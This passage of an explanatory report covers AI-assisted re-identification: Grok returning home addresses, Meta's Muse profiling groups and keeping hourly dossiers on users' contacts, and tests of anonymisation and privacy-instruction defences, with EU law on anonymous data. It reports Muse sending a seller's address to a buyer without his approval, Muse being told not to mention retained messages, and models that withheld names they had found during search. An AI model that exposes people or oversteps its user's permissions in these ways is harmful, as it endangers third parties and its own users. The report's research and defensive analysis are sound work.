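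Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of the 33 people. Bitdefender's *Privacy concerns raised* reports that it returned out-of-date home addresses for seven others and work addresses for another four, so Grok gave a real address, past or present, for 21 people in total. If the names had been a random sample, the true rate for current home addresses could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, but journalists don't usually pick names at random.

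Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, connects the result to data brokers and urges chatbot companies not to make this kind of doxxing easier. If a broker's page already listed the address beside the name, Grok inferred very little, but it still had to identify which of several people with the same name the user meant, which is a linking task. The user also didn't have to find the page, and practical obscurity depends on that kind of effort.

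The seven outdated addresses put the people who live there now at risk, because someone in a rage could turn up looking for a former resident.

### Muse and strangers' accounts

Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant agent, in September 2026. Within weeks, journalists from the investigative outlet Hunterbrook spent two days asking it to find people in particular groups. According to Antipov's account of their report, these included undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, Iranian dissidents, immigration officers and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts for each request, sometimes with a person's full name or employer.

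The journalists also tested Muse on obscure and pseudonymous accounts. It named one person whose identity news organisations had withheld for fear of persecution, linked several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner, and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person using the username and information from the open web.

Most re-identification research starts from one account or text and looks for the person behind it. Hunterbrook's requests started from a characteristic and asked for people who have it, so the person asking didn't need a target in mind. The test therefore better imitates someone who wants to harass a whole group.

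It is a poor test of accuracy, though. Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request, but some of their owners may not have belonged to the group. Someone who once posted in support of a dissident could be listed as a dissident and face the same consequences as an actual one. The three identifications were successes, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

Muse sometimes refused such requests because of the risk of profiling or persecution, but not consistently. Meta's terms forbid using its AI services for surveillance or to violate others' privacy. Antipov points out that Muse can search posts on Facebook and Instagram, while rival assistants have no comparable access because Meta doesn't offer a general tool for it. The results may therefore be weak evidence about other companies' assistants.

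Meta designed much of Muse's security to protect the person using it. Each user's copy runs on a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, and a second agent is supposed to ask for permission before sensitive actions. These measures don't protect the people on the lists, who may never have used Muse.

### Assistants that read the inbox and remember

Muse also collects information about people its user knows. Users connect their email, messages and other accounts to let Muse run errands for them, so it doesn't need to search for this information.

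Suppose a woman connects her calendar, inbox and messages to an AI assistant. Her calendar contains a weekly appointment labelled only with a street name, her inbox contains a receipt from a fertility clinic on that street, and in a message she tells her sister that nobody at work must know yet. She has probably never put these three items together, but the assistant can combine them in one note. It can also combine information about her friends. If one friend writes that he has a new job and another mentions that this friend left his old job after a quarrel, the assistant can record both facts on a page about him, though he has never used the assistant.

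TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, based on internal instructions the magazine analysed, that Muse updates pages every hour on its user and on the people who appear in chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how people met, their shared interests, and their disputes and "tensions and alliances". The instructions also tell Muse to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud" and to note which kinds of prompt the user responds to. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays a similar account from WIRED, including the hourly updates.

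A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share". Users can tell it to forget things. Meta says it does not pass the data to its advertising system or to other people's agents, although Muse does send the company general lessons after removing identifying details. Meta also plans to offer encryption that would prevent the company itself from accessing the data.

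The reply about choice is weak when the data involves other people. The woman in the example chose to connect her inbox, which also contained information about friends who had not made that choice. Forgetting also has limits. TIME found that the original message can remain in the chat after Muse has forgotten its contents, and that Muse has instructions not to mention this.

Outsiders could examine Muse's instructions and notes because Meta lets users open the files that contain them. The instructions are evidence of what Meta wanted the agent to do, but they don't show how complete the pages are or how often Muse gets a relationship wrong. A user could check the page about themselves, much as Paleka and colleagues' volunteers checked their dossiers, but the friend can't check his because he doesn't know it exists.

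The experiments on ChatGPT histories, on unprompted linking between two tables and on agents' discretion each measure part of this. An assistant that can read years of someone's email combines all three situations.

Collecting everything in one place also makes a security failure more harmful. In September 2026, an outside researcher found a flaw that, as Antipov reports, could have given an attacker access to another user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. Meta strengthened its safety warnings afterwards. In October, Meta suspended the feature for sharing Muse chats because outsiders could find some of the shared conversations, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). An intruder who reaches an assistant's notes gets data that the assistant has already linked, although neither of these failures involved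 linking.

### Harm to particular people

One of the few detailed accounts of a real incident concerns a man in Toronto who was selling a keyboard on Facebook. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays a story in the *Guardian*, reports that Muse answered a buyer in the seller's name, agreed on a price and sent the seller's address, all without the seller's knowledge. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse told him that the seller was at home. Nobody came out, and the family left after 20 minutes.

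He had entered the address as the pickup location but said he never gave Muse permission to send it to buyers. Muse passed on a fact it already had, to a person and at a moment its user had not approved. Tests of agents' discretion are designed to detect this kind of failure. The harm was small, but the same mistake might have seriously harmed a seller hiding from a former partner.

A second case is closer to re-identification. Delimiter, a technology site, relays a 404 Media report that Grok revealed the legal name and date of birth of an adult film performer who works under a stage name. Stalkers can use a performer's legal name to find their home and family. The account doesn't establish how Grok obtained the name. Grok may have repeated it from some web page, making it easier to find. If it instead worked out the name from separate clues, this would be a real-life example of what the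 experiments measure.

Public lists of AI incidents are of little help in finding more such cases. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it could. Its entry on the glasses, *Harvard Students Demonstrate Privacy Risks of AI-Powered Smart Glasses* (2024), describes the students' project as actual doxxing. Another, *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), classes the exposure of addresses as a realised harm, based on press articles published in the days after Futurism's test. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore mix demonstrations and journalists' tests with cases that have real victims. The monitor also uses AI to write at least some of its text, and carries a warning that its contents should not be taken as the OECD's official view.

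### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) that it had banned China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT for surveillance planning, "targeted profiling, and research on critics and other individuals".

One of the banned users had ChatGPT help with project plans and promotional material for a tool that would search social media for political, ethnic or religious content. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* reports that the work was supposedly for a government client. Another user had ChatGPT help draft a proposal for a system that would track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and compare them with police records. That system would link personal data on a large scale, but the model only helped write the proposal.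 According to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*, OpenAI said the accounts did not use its models for the monitoring itself, and it could not verify whether any government body used the social media tool.

A case in Anthropic's August 2025 report is closer to what the experiments test, because the model worked on the personal data itself. The report describes someone who used Claude to analyse data that malware had stolen from people's computers, and to profile the victims (Anthropic, 2025). But such data often includes names, so the profiling may have required little or no re-identification.

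Criminals also select victims by their attributes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier scam that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The scammers used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages. That is the only use of ChatGPT in the published description, although a model could also have picked out the men, since models infer age and profession well.

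Surveillance is also one of seven areas of harm in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The separate category suggests that surveillance is more than a rare form of misuse, but it doesn't show how many people were watched.

The closest thing to a count covers cyberattacks. Anthropic sorted 832 banned accounts by the stage of an attack in which they used AI, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. About 67% had used it to write malicious software. The first stage, reconnaissance, can include research on victims, but a classification of hacking techniques would not normally include someone who looks up a former partner.

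### Rare, or unseen

Few of these cases involve a model that linked scattered details to expose somebody. One explanation is that such misuse is rare. People who want an address can already buy it from a data broker, and several of the disclosed operations used models for paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives examples of criminals who added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. If most offenders behave like that, researchers may still be the main people using agents for careful re-identification.

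The other explanation is that such misuse happens but goes unnoticed. The published cases come almost entirely from the providers, and a provider can investigate only what it notices on its own service. A stalker's request for an address may look the same as an old friend's. Victims seldom find out how a stranger learned where they live, so they have no reason to report a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may also use different models at different stages of an operation, so each company sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) similarly notes that OpenAI is one AI company among many. No provider sees what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. That gap is serious because two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the best five in Wen and Li's test of re-identification with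 web search.

The number of published cases can't show how common misuse is without an estimate of how much gets detected. Ten known cases would mean about 20 in total if providers caught half of all cases, and 100,000 if they caught one in 10,000. Nobody has published a figure that would help to choose between these detection rates.

The lack of reports is better evidence of rarity for some kinds of misuse than for others. If somebody had used an agent to name thousands of forum users and posted the list, many victims would have noticed, so this has probably been rare. The same argument doesn't work for an employer who quietly investigates one applicant, or for a man who looks for the woman who left him, because the victim may never find out.

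The evidence also lags behind the products. Anthropic's latest report covers events only up to August 2026, the month before Muse came out, and cases of stalking or persecution can take years to reach a court or a newspaper.

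## Tests of defences

Nobody knows how often people use agents to expose others, but researchers have begun to measure what makes it harder. Someone can change a text before publishing it, a company can restrict what its model will do, and websites and their users can limit what an agent can find. Researchers have tested changes to the text far more than the other two defences. Most defences have a drawback, because the details that identify a person are often the ones that make a text worth reading.

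### Removing names and other entities

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs commonly use software to mask *named entities*, such as people, places, companies and dates. This software would mask little in the vet's forum posts about the closed bridge and her twins.

Wen and Li tested Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for removing personal data, and several other ways of editing the text. They gave 12 model configurations edited versions of 143 AgentDoxx interviews, each of which at least one of the 12 had already identified.

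| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Entities masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Identifying passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

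The last column is the better guide to the risk, since an attacker can choose the best model.

Wen and Li report that after entity masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3 alone scored 85.3%, so this figure is right only if no other model identified anyone Kimi K3 missed. With false details, the share identified by at least one configuration was about 13 points higher than the best single score, so the true figure for entity masking is probably above 85.3%.

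The sample, however, leans towards people who are easy to find. Kimi K3 had identified the interviewee in 97% of the sampled interviews, but in only about 77% of all the interviews that any model had solved. Masking may work better on the solved interviews outside the sample. If the 75.1% comes from the same runs that Wen and Li used to choose the sample, a second run on the unchanged text would probably have scored a little lower, so slightly less of the drops may be due to the defences.

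For the rows on identifying passages, Wen and Li used records of attackers' searches to train a small open-weight model to find the phrases the attackers had relied on. Removing those phrases worked much better than masking entities, but it also removed six times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better targeting.

Oh and colleagues, in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, measured what a model can infer from text after masking. A program trained to mask entities in court judgments hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers completely, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still infer about two-thirds of the personal information about the people involved. Some of this information would be hard to remove from any readable judgment, since a pronoun is enough to reveal someone's sex, but an agent would use such facts as quasi-identifiers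 in a search.

### Replacing true details with false ones

An editor can replace a detail with a plausible false one, such as a different city or employer, instead of deleting it. Wen and Li had a model do this for each fact on their list about the interviewee. The edits changed less than 1% of the characters but more than halved average accuracy, and in 44 of the 143 interviews, no configuration could identify the person.

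Some models identified the person despite the false details. If an edit missed one mention of a fact, the remaining mention could lead to the person. Several models that reason before answering also flagged contradictions between the interview and the right person's history, but attributed them to transcription errors and still named that person. The editing model worked from a list of facts that Wen and Li had already found on the web, whereas a company that publishes real interviews would have to guess which details are searchable.

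False details also make a text less useful in a way that counting changed characters doesn't measure. If the text describes a pharmacist in Cork who distrusts AI summaries as a nurse in Leeds, a researcher may draw conclusions about nurses from a pharmacist's opinion.

A program can avoid this drawback by putting the true details back afterwards. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes software that runs on a user's own device, replaces names, addresses and similar details before a question goes to a chatbot, and restores them in the answer. Over 1,123 queries, the altered questions scored 95% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 82% when the software inserted blank labels.

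Jathanna then asked a Claude model to recover the original details from 100 queries, and it recovered none. This result was almost certain, because the fake values have no connection to the real ones. The test did not measure whether the rest of the query could still identify the user, which is the harder problem. The software also protects people only from the chatbot's provider, not from strangers who read their public posts.

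### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

Staab and colleagues followed their work on attribute inference with a defence called *adversarial anonymisation*, which uses a model's ability to infer personal details to find out what needs hiding. Li and colleagues describe the method as a loop:

1. A model plays the attacker. It reads the text and infers attributes such as age, location and occupation.
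2. A model rewrites the text to hide the clues behind those inferences.
3. The attacker reads the new version and tries again.
4. The loop ends when the attacker can no longer infer anything, or after a set number of rounds.

For example, the simulated attacker would infer Melbourne from the comment about the hook turn, and the rewrite might then mention only a slow junction.

Oh and colleagues compared adversarial anonymisation with asking a model to redact a list of categories, using GPT-4.1 for both. On short online posts, adversarial anonymisation hid 87% of the personal information and redaction hid 80%. Redaction did better on court judgments, where it hid 67% and adversarial anonymisation hid 36%.

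They attribute the reversal to the method's focus on a single person. A judgment in their collection mentions about four people on average, and the method tries to protect only the one who brought the case. This can explain only part of the reversal, because the method protected even that person less well than redaction did (45% against 64%). The judgments are also about 15 times as long as the posts, which leaves more clues. The rewritten judgments scored better for readability and meaning than the redacted ones, so the method may have hidden less partly because it changed less.

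### Anonymising against agents that search

The simulated attacker in this loop looks for a fixed set of attributes and can't search the web. The loop may therefore remove someone's age and city but leave in a mention of an unusual project that a web search would link to their staff page.

AURA, which Li and colleagues developed in 2026, is meant to fix this. A model with web search first reads the interview and lists other details that might identify the person. AURA then runs the loop to find which passages need to change, blanks them out in the original, and generates several sets of replacements. One model checks how much it can still infer from each version, and another estimates how much useful content each has lost. AURA picks the version that reveals least, breaking ties by usefulness. The model with web search runs only at the start, because running it in every round would cost too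 much.

The test used the 53 Anthropic interviews that Li and colleagues had matched to a person or a small group. Three models with web search tried to re-identify the interviewees after each kind of anonymisation. To measure how useful the anonymised text remained, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee with what that person said, and checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a model could still recover. Comparing how teachers and engineers use AI, for example, requires knowing both an interviewee's job and what they said.

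| Method | Interviews identified out of 53 (lowest and highest of three attackers) | Paired facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entity masking (Presidio) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with details found by search (GPT-4.1) | 0–6 | 72.0% |
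| AURA, with details found by search (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 2–7 | 76.1% |

The two single rewrites show the trade-off most clearly. The detailed instructions covered what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model preserved nearly everything, including the information the attackers needed.

Adding the details found by search sharply reduced the number of identifications but barely reduced usefulness (72.7% against 72.0%). This is the most encouraging result in the study because it suggests that many identifying details contribute little to the analysis. When both methods hid the same eight attributes, the advantage in usefulness over adversarial anonymisation was less certain, at 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 12.7).

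With only 53 interviews, a count of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Wen and Li's repeated searches also showed that agents sometimes fail on unchanged interviews, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than the counts themselves. Rewriting also does some damage that the paired facts don't measure. People who compared 122 rewritten passages with the originals judged that 87% kept the original meaning.

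One of the AURA versions in the table uses an open-weight model, so an organisation can anonymise interviews on its own computers without sending the originals to an AI company.

### Synthetic text for a whole account

All these methods treat one document at a time, but people who post under a username often leave many posts. Sixteen posts together may reveal a lot about their writer's style even if each one reveals little. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) therefore choose replacements for all of an account's posts together.

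Their program reduces each post to a summary and has a model write several new versions of it. It discards the half that are closest in style to the original. From the rest, it picks versions that make two batches of the same person's posts look less like each other and more like posts by other people. For each candidate version *c*, it minimises this score:

L(c) = α × s_partner(c) − (1 − α) × s_crowd(c)

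Here s_partner is the similarity between the two batches by the same person, s_crowd is the similarity to the closest batches by other people, and α sets the balance between them.

In a test on 250 bloggers, with posts in batches of 16, an author-matching program ranked the right person in its top eight 61% of the time after the new method had rewritten the posts. The figure was 84% and 94% with two earlier rewriting methods, and random guessing would give about 3%. The new method is a clear improvement, but the program could still easily shortlist most of the bloggers.

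The attackers in this test compared writing styles and didn't search the web. That limits the result because the method deliberately keeps each post's meaning. Ma and colleagues found that synthetic versions of posts by people in financial hardship still contained details such as the name of a disease. A web-searching agent could use those details even if the style had changed.

A defence that makes someone resemble other people can also lead an attacker to identify the wrong person. Ma and colleagues warn of this, and Wen and Li make the same point about defences in general. When an agent names the wrong person, the harm moves to them, so tests should count wrong names as well as right ones.

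### Differential privacy

None of the methods so far comes with a guarantee that it will work against a better attacker. *Differential privacy* does. It requires a program to add enough randomness that its output would have been almost as likely if the input had been different. For any two inputs x and x′ and any output y, a program M must satisfy:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.1 times as likely under one input as under another, so the output reveals very little about which input produced it. This holds whatever else the attacker knows and however good future models become.

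Small values of ε are hard to use with text, because an output that has to be almost equally likely for any two inputs can't convey much about either. DP-MLM, the method that Li and colleagues tested, applies the guarantee to one token (a word or part of one) at a time, with ε between 10 and 140. At ε = 10, a replacement can be 22,000 times as likely under one original token as under another. The bounds multiply across a text, so for two tokens the factor can reach about 485 million. At these settings the formal guarantee is very weak, and any protection in practice comes from the damage to the text.

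At ε = 10, none of the three attackers identified anyone, but none of the paired facts were preserved. At ε = 140, 59% of the paired facts were preserved and the attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. The AURA version that used Qwen preserved more facts and let the attackers identify fewer people than at ε = 140, even though it offers no formal guarantee.

Oh and colleagues tested DP-Prompt, which has a model paraphrase a text with more randomness in its choice of words. On short posts, GPT-4.1's paraphrases hid only 13% of the personal information. Those from the much smaller Llama 3.1 hid 48% but scored considerably worse for quality. A capable model can evidently change the words and still convey the same facts.

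### Telling the model to protect privacy

Nobody can rewrite text that is already public, but a company can instruct its model not to identify people. Wen and Li added such an instruction to the *system prompt*, the text that sets a model's behaviour before the user writes anything. Average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than from any change to the text.

The instruction's effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting identified more than 95% of the people before the instruction was added and named nobody correctly afterwards. Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half. The identification rate for GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting fell only from 61.5% to 58.0%, and Llama-4 Maverick's rose slightly.

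When models ignored the instruction, they often named the wrong person, which exposes innocent people too. Across all 12 configurations, 727 answers named someone, but only about 370 included the right person. Llama-4 Maverick named somebody in 139 of the 143 interviews and was right in 68.

The models that obeyed often withheld the name only in their final answer. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had retrieved it during its search. 58% of these answers still described the person, sometimes with a job title and two institutions, which would be enough for a reader to find the name. Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the right name in 62% of the interviews and GPT-5.6 Terra in 18%, although both scored zero. Anyone who can read the record of a model's searches may find the name there.

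Ko and colleagues tested a similar instruction on InferLink, where agents compare two tables that share one person. The table below shows the results averaged over the three kinds of cue.

| Request | Model | People linked, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Ordinary | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Ordinary | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
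| Open search | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| Open search | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Open search | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Targeted search | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Targeted search | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Targeted search | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

Linking fell to near zero except when o4-mini had a named target. Claude 4.5 had the largest drop in task success, from 0.99 to 0.45, also with a named target. Ko and colleagues describe this as excessive refusal that also blocked legitimate analysis.

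That reading is doubtful because the user's task in a targeted search is to find one customer's anonymous record, so a model that protects the customer should fail. GPT-5 linked only 2% of the targets and still scored 0.82, so the score must reflect something other than finding the record. The ordinary requests are a fairer test of how much protection reduces task success, since an analyst can often answer them without exposing anybody. On those requests, Claude 4.5's task success fell by only 0.05 while its linking fell from 77% to 7%, which looks like a worthwhile trade-off.

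Refusals and monitoring are limited because many steps in a search for someone look the same as ordinary work, such as summarising a profile. Lermen and colleagues add that neither measure protects against open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and no provider monitors their use.

### Limiting what an agent can find

In an online post about their study, Lermen and colleagues call restrictions on data access the most effective short-term defence. They recommend that platforms limit how fast a program can request user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These are recommendations rather than test results, but the reasoning is sound for large-scale matching. Their experiments compared each account with up to 89,000 others, which is impossible without collecting the profiles. Such limits should do much less to hinder an agent that investigates one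 person, because it may need only a few pages.

AgentDoxx offers indirect evidence of how much deletion could achieve. When Wen and Li switched off web search, the models could use only what they remembered, much as if every page about the person had disappeared after training. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash would have kept about half of their successes. Deletion would therefore help people the models know little about, probably including most of the public, but would do less for those with a long public record. Deleting pages also leaves copies and other people's posts untouched.

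Lermen and colleagues' experiments on Reddit suggest that opening a separate account may not help much either if its owner keeps writing about the same things. Discussing different topics on each account may help more, since their program rarely linked people who had discussed only one film in both places. The researchers advise pseudonymous users to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts, because an agent could probably identify anyone whom such a team could.

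A person can also try to mislead an agent by leaving false information online. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer. According to 爱范儿, they thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on social media profiles, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

The agent cross-checked its sources and wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was deliberately planting misleading information. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, leading the agent to spend an extra 5% of its budget on checking. That would be roughly $5 at the study's average of about $100 per dossier.

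False details worked much better in the AgentDoxx interviews than for the volunteer, probably because the edits replaced the true details in the only text the agent started with. The volunteer's true details were still online elsewhere, so the agent could compare them with the planted ones. A person who had given false details from the beginning might be harder to expose, but one volunteer is too few to settle this. The attempt may have backfired a little, since the dossier recorded that the volunteer had something to hide.

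### How current the tests are

The attackers in these tests vary widely in age and ability, so a good result for one defence may partly reflect a weak opponent.

| Defence | Most capable attackers tested | Could they search the web? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity masking, false details, removal of identifying passages | GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 | Yes |
| Adversarial anonymisation, AURA, DP-MLM | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash | Yes |
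| Synthetic text for whole accounts | Programs that match writing style | No |
| Fake details in chatbot queries | One Claude model, on 100 queries | No |
| Privacy instructions (AgentDoxx) | GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 | Yes |
| Privacy instructions (InferLink) | o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 | No |
| False clues online | Paleka and colleagues' agent, on one volunteer | Yes |

The AgentDoxx tests, which included GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026, are the closest to current conditions. AURA has the best combination of privacy and usefulness, but only against weaker attackers. None of the tests in the table included Claude Fable 5.2, which can name many authors from a single text without searching. Desai and colleagues used newer models, from autumn 2026, but tested only one defence, disguising a writer's style, which helped only partly.

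Results can vary greatly depending on which model is used as the attacker. After entity masking, GPT-5.1 identified 26 of Li and colleagues' 53 interviewees and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40. When a more capable model appears, a company can revise an instruction but can't recall an interview that people have already downloaded.

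## Whether linkable data still counts as anonymous in law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. The holder of an anonymous dataset therefore needs no legal basis under the GDPR to use or share it, and the people in it have no right under that law to see or delete anything. This gives anyone who publishes interviews or sells location traces a strong reason to call them anonymous. Whether data count as anonymous depends partly on how much work it would take to identify someone, and AI agents have reduced that work.

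### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data, or anyone else, could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The factors to weigh include the cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology, according to the text on DSGVO-Portal. IAPP's *Recital 26, the Digital Omnibus and why deidentification statements are becoming inevitable* explains that a theoretical chance of success with unlimited time and money is not enough.

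The *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* apply the test in detail. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued them in July 2026 as a draft for consultation. The guidelines count a person as identified, even without a name, if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. An advertising company that recognises the same device on several websites has therefore identified its user, even if it knows the user only by a code. By this definition, two pseudonymous accounts that a program has linked could be personal data before anyone attaches a real name to them.

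The EDPB proposes asking whether any record contains a combination of details unique to one person, whether anyone could link a record to other data about the same person, and whether anyone could infer something specific about an individual from the data. If the answer to all three questions is no, the dataset is anonymous. If any answer is yes, it needs a closer look. The answer to the first question would be yes for almost any interview or posting history, because no two are alike.

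General patterns don't count under the third check. If a bank's old loan records show that people in a certain situation often default, applying that pattern to a new customer doesn't make the records personal data about that customer. By contrast, if a phone spends every night in one building and every working day in another, anyone with its location data can infer where its owner lives and works.

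### What changes when a search costs a few dollars

Thees and colleagues used an agent to name 18 of 43 volunteers from this kind of trace. They argue that many data custodians have relied on *de facto anonymity*, meaning that identification was possible but took too much work to be a realistic threat. The agent weakens that defence because each correct name cost only about $5.35, including failed attempts. The researchers advise custodians to plan for attackers with agents and to use methods with formal guarantees.

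The argument is persuasive, although they did not measure the saving. They mention hours of work by a skilled analyst, but no analyst attempted the same traces. The stronger part of the argument is that a few dollars is so little that a custodian could hardly call the effort disproportionate.

The EDPB takes a similar view, in more cautious terms. It considers most known re-identification techniques cheap enough already, and thinks the main remaining difficulty is collecting the outside information they need. It expects agents to make this easier where the information is public. So the recital's cost factor should still protect data that an attacker could match only with a hospital's internal files, but it will give much less protection to data that anyone can match with staff pages and public registers.

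Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. If the 43 matches that Wen and Li reported among Anthropic's 1,250 interviews are correct, they would make the whole collection personal data unless the holder treated those interviews separately. This wouldn't make the publication unlawful, since consent can be a legal basis and Anthropic has said that the participants consented.

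Confidence scores also affect whether data counts as anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which. The EDPB does not count this as successful identification. In AgentDoxx, however, several models' confidence scores usually separated their right guesses from their wrong ones. A program that gives no answer when its confidence is low avoids some false matches, but by the EDPB's reasoning it also makes the data it searches more likely to count as personal.

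A custodian could reply that re-identification is illegal, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has accepted that illegal means of identifying people can be disregarded. The EDPB would make an exception where evidence shows that people ignore the prohibition or that nobody enforces it effectively. That evidence may be easy to find for open-weight models, whose use no provider monitors. The EDPB also advises against treating a contractual ban as a legal one, so an AI company's terms of use would probably do little to support the custodian's argument.

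Data can also stop being anonymous as technology improves. The EDPB calls it good practice to reassess the risk periodically, but does not expect holders to redo assessments they made under its predecessor's 2014 guidance. A new assessment may come too late to help people whose data have already been released.

### Coded data in a recipient's hands

Often only one organisation can connect a record to a name. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key that matched codes to names. Some respondents complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

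Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three findings from the Court of Justice's judgment of 4 September 2025. The court found that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them. It also found that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, are not always personal data for the recipient. However, an organisation's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data applies when it collects the data, so the SRB should have told them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

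The same file can therefore be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for an independent research institute that can't identify the patients. But as the EDPB reads the ruling, if the institute might pass the file to someone who could reasonably identify them, the data are personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the institute too. A company that only processes data on a client's behalf must also treat them as personal if the client can identify the people, so a business can't avoid the law by sending coded customer records to an AI provider that works on its instructions.

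The ruling leaves a recipient's abilities to be judged case by case, and an agent with web access increases them. The EDPB points to an earlier case, *OC v Commission*, about a press release that didn't name the person it described. The Court assessed the release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because they were among its intended readers and had better research skills than most people. An agent gives a much wider group of readers some of those skills. Taking that into account would be a modest step for a court, though no ruling described here has done so.

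### The Commission's proposed definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. One change would have rewritten the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. It also would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

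The Commission presented this as a clarification. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists greater legal certainty about pseudonymised data among the proposal's aims, alongside innovation and easier compliance. There is also a practical case for the proposal. A small company that analyses coded records it can't decode can't easily answer a request from someone who wants to see their own data. If the law treats those records as personal anyway, the company has less reason to pay for good pseudonymisation.

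Critics said the change went further than the Court had. In *Deja vu in data protection*, Stalla-Bourdillon accepts that the Commission seemed only to restate the Court's words, but warns that rewriting the definition is risky. The proposed rule on later recipients supports the critics because it conflicts with the EDPB's reading of *EDPS v SRB*. Under that rule, a reseller that couldn't identify anyone in a dataset could more easily treat it as anonymous, even when selling it to a buyer who could identify people.

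The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted the law to define what personal data is instead of what it is not. They also objected to letting the Commission alone decide later when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The campaign group EDRi welcomed the member states' first compromise, which removed several of the changes it considered most dangerous, but still called for the whole package to be rejected in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

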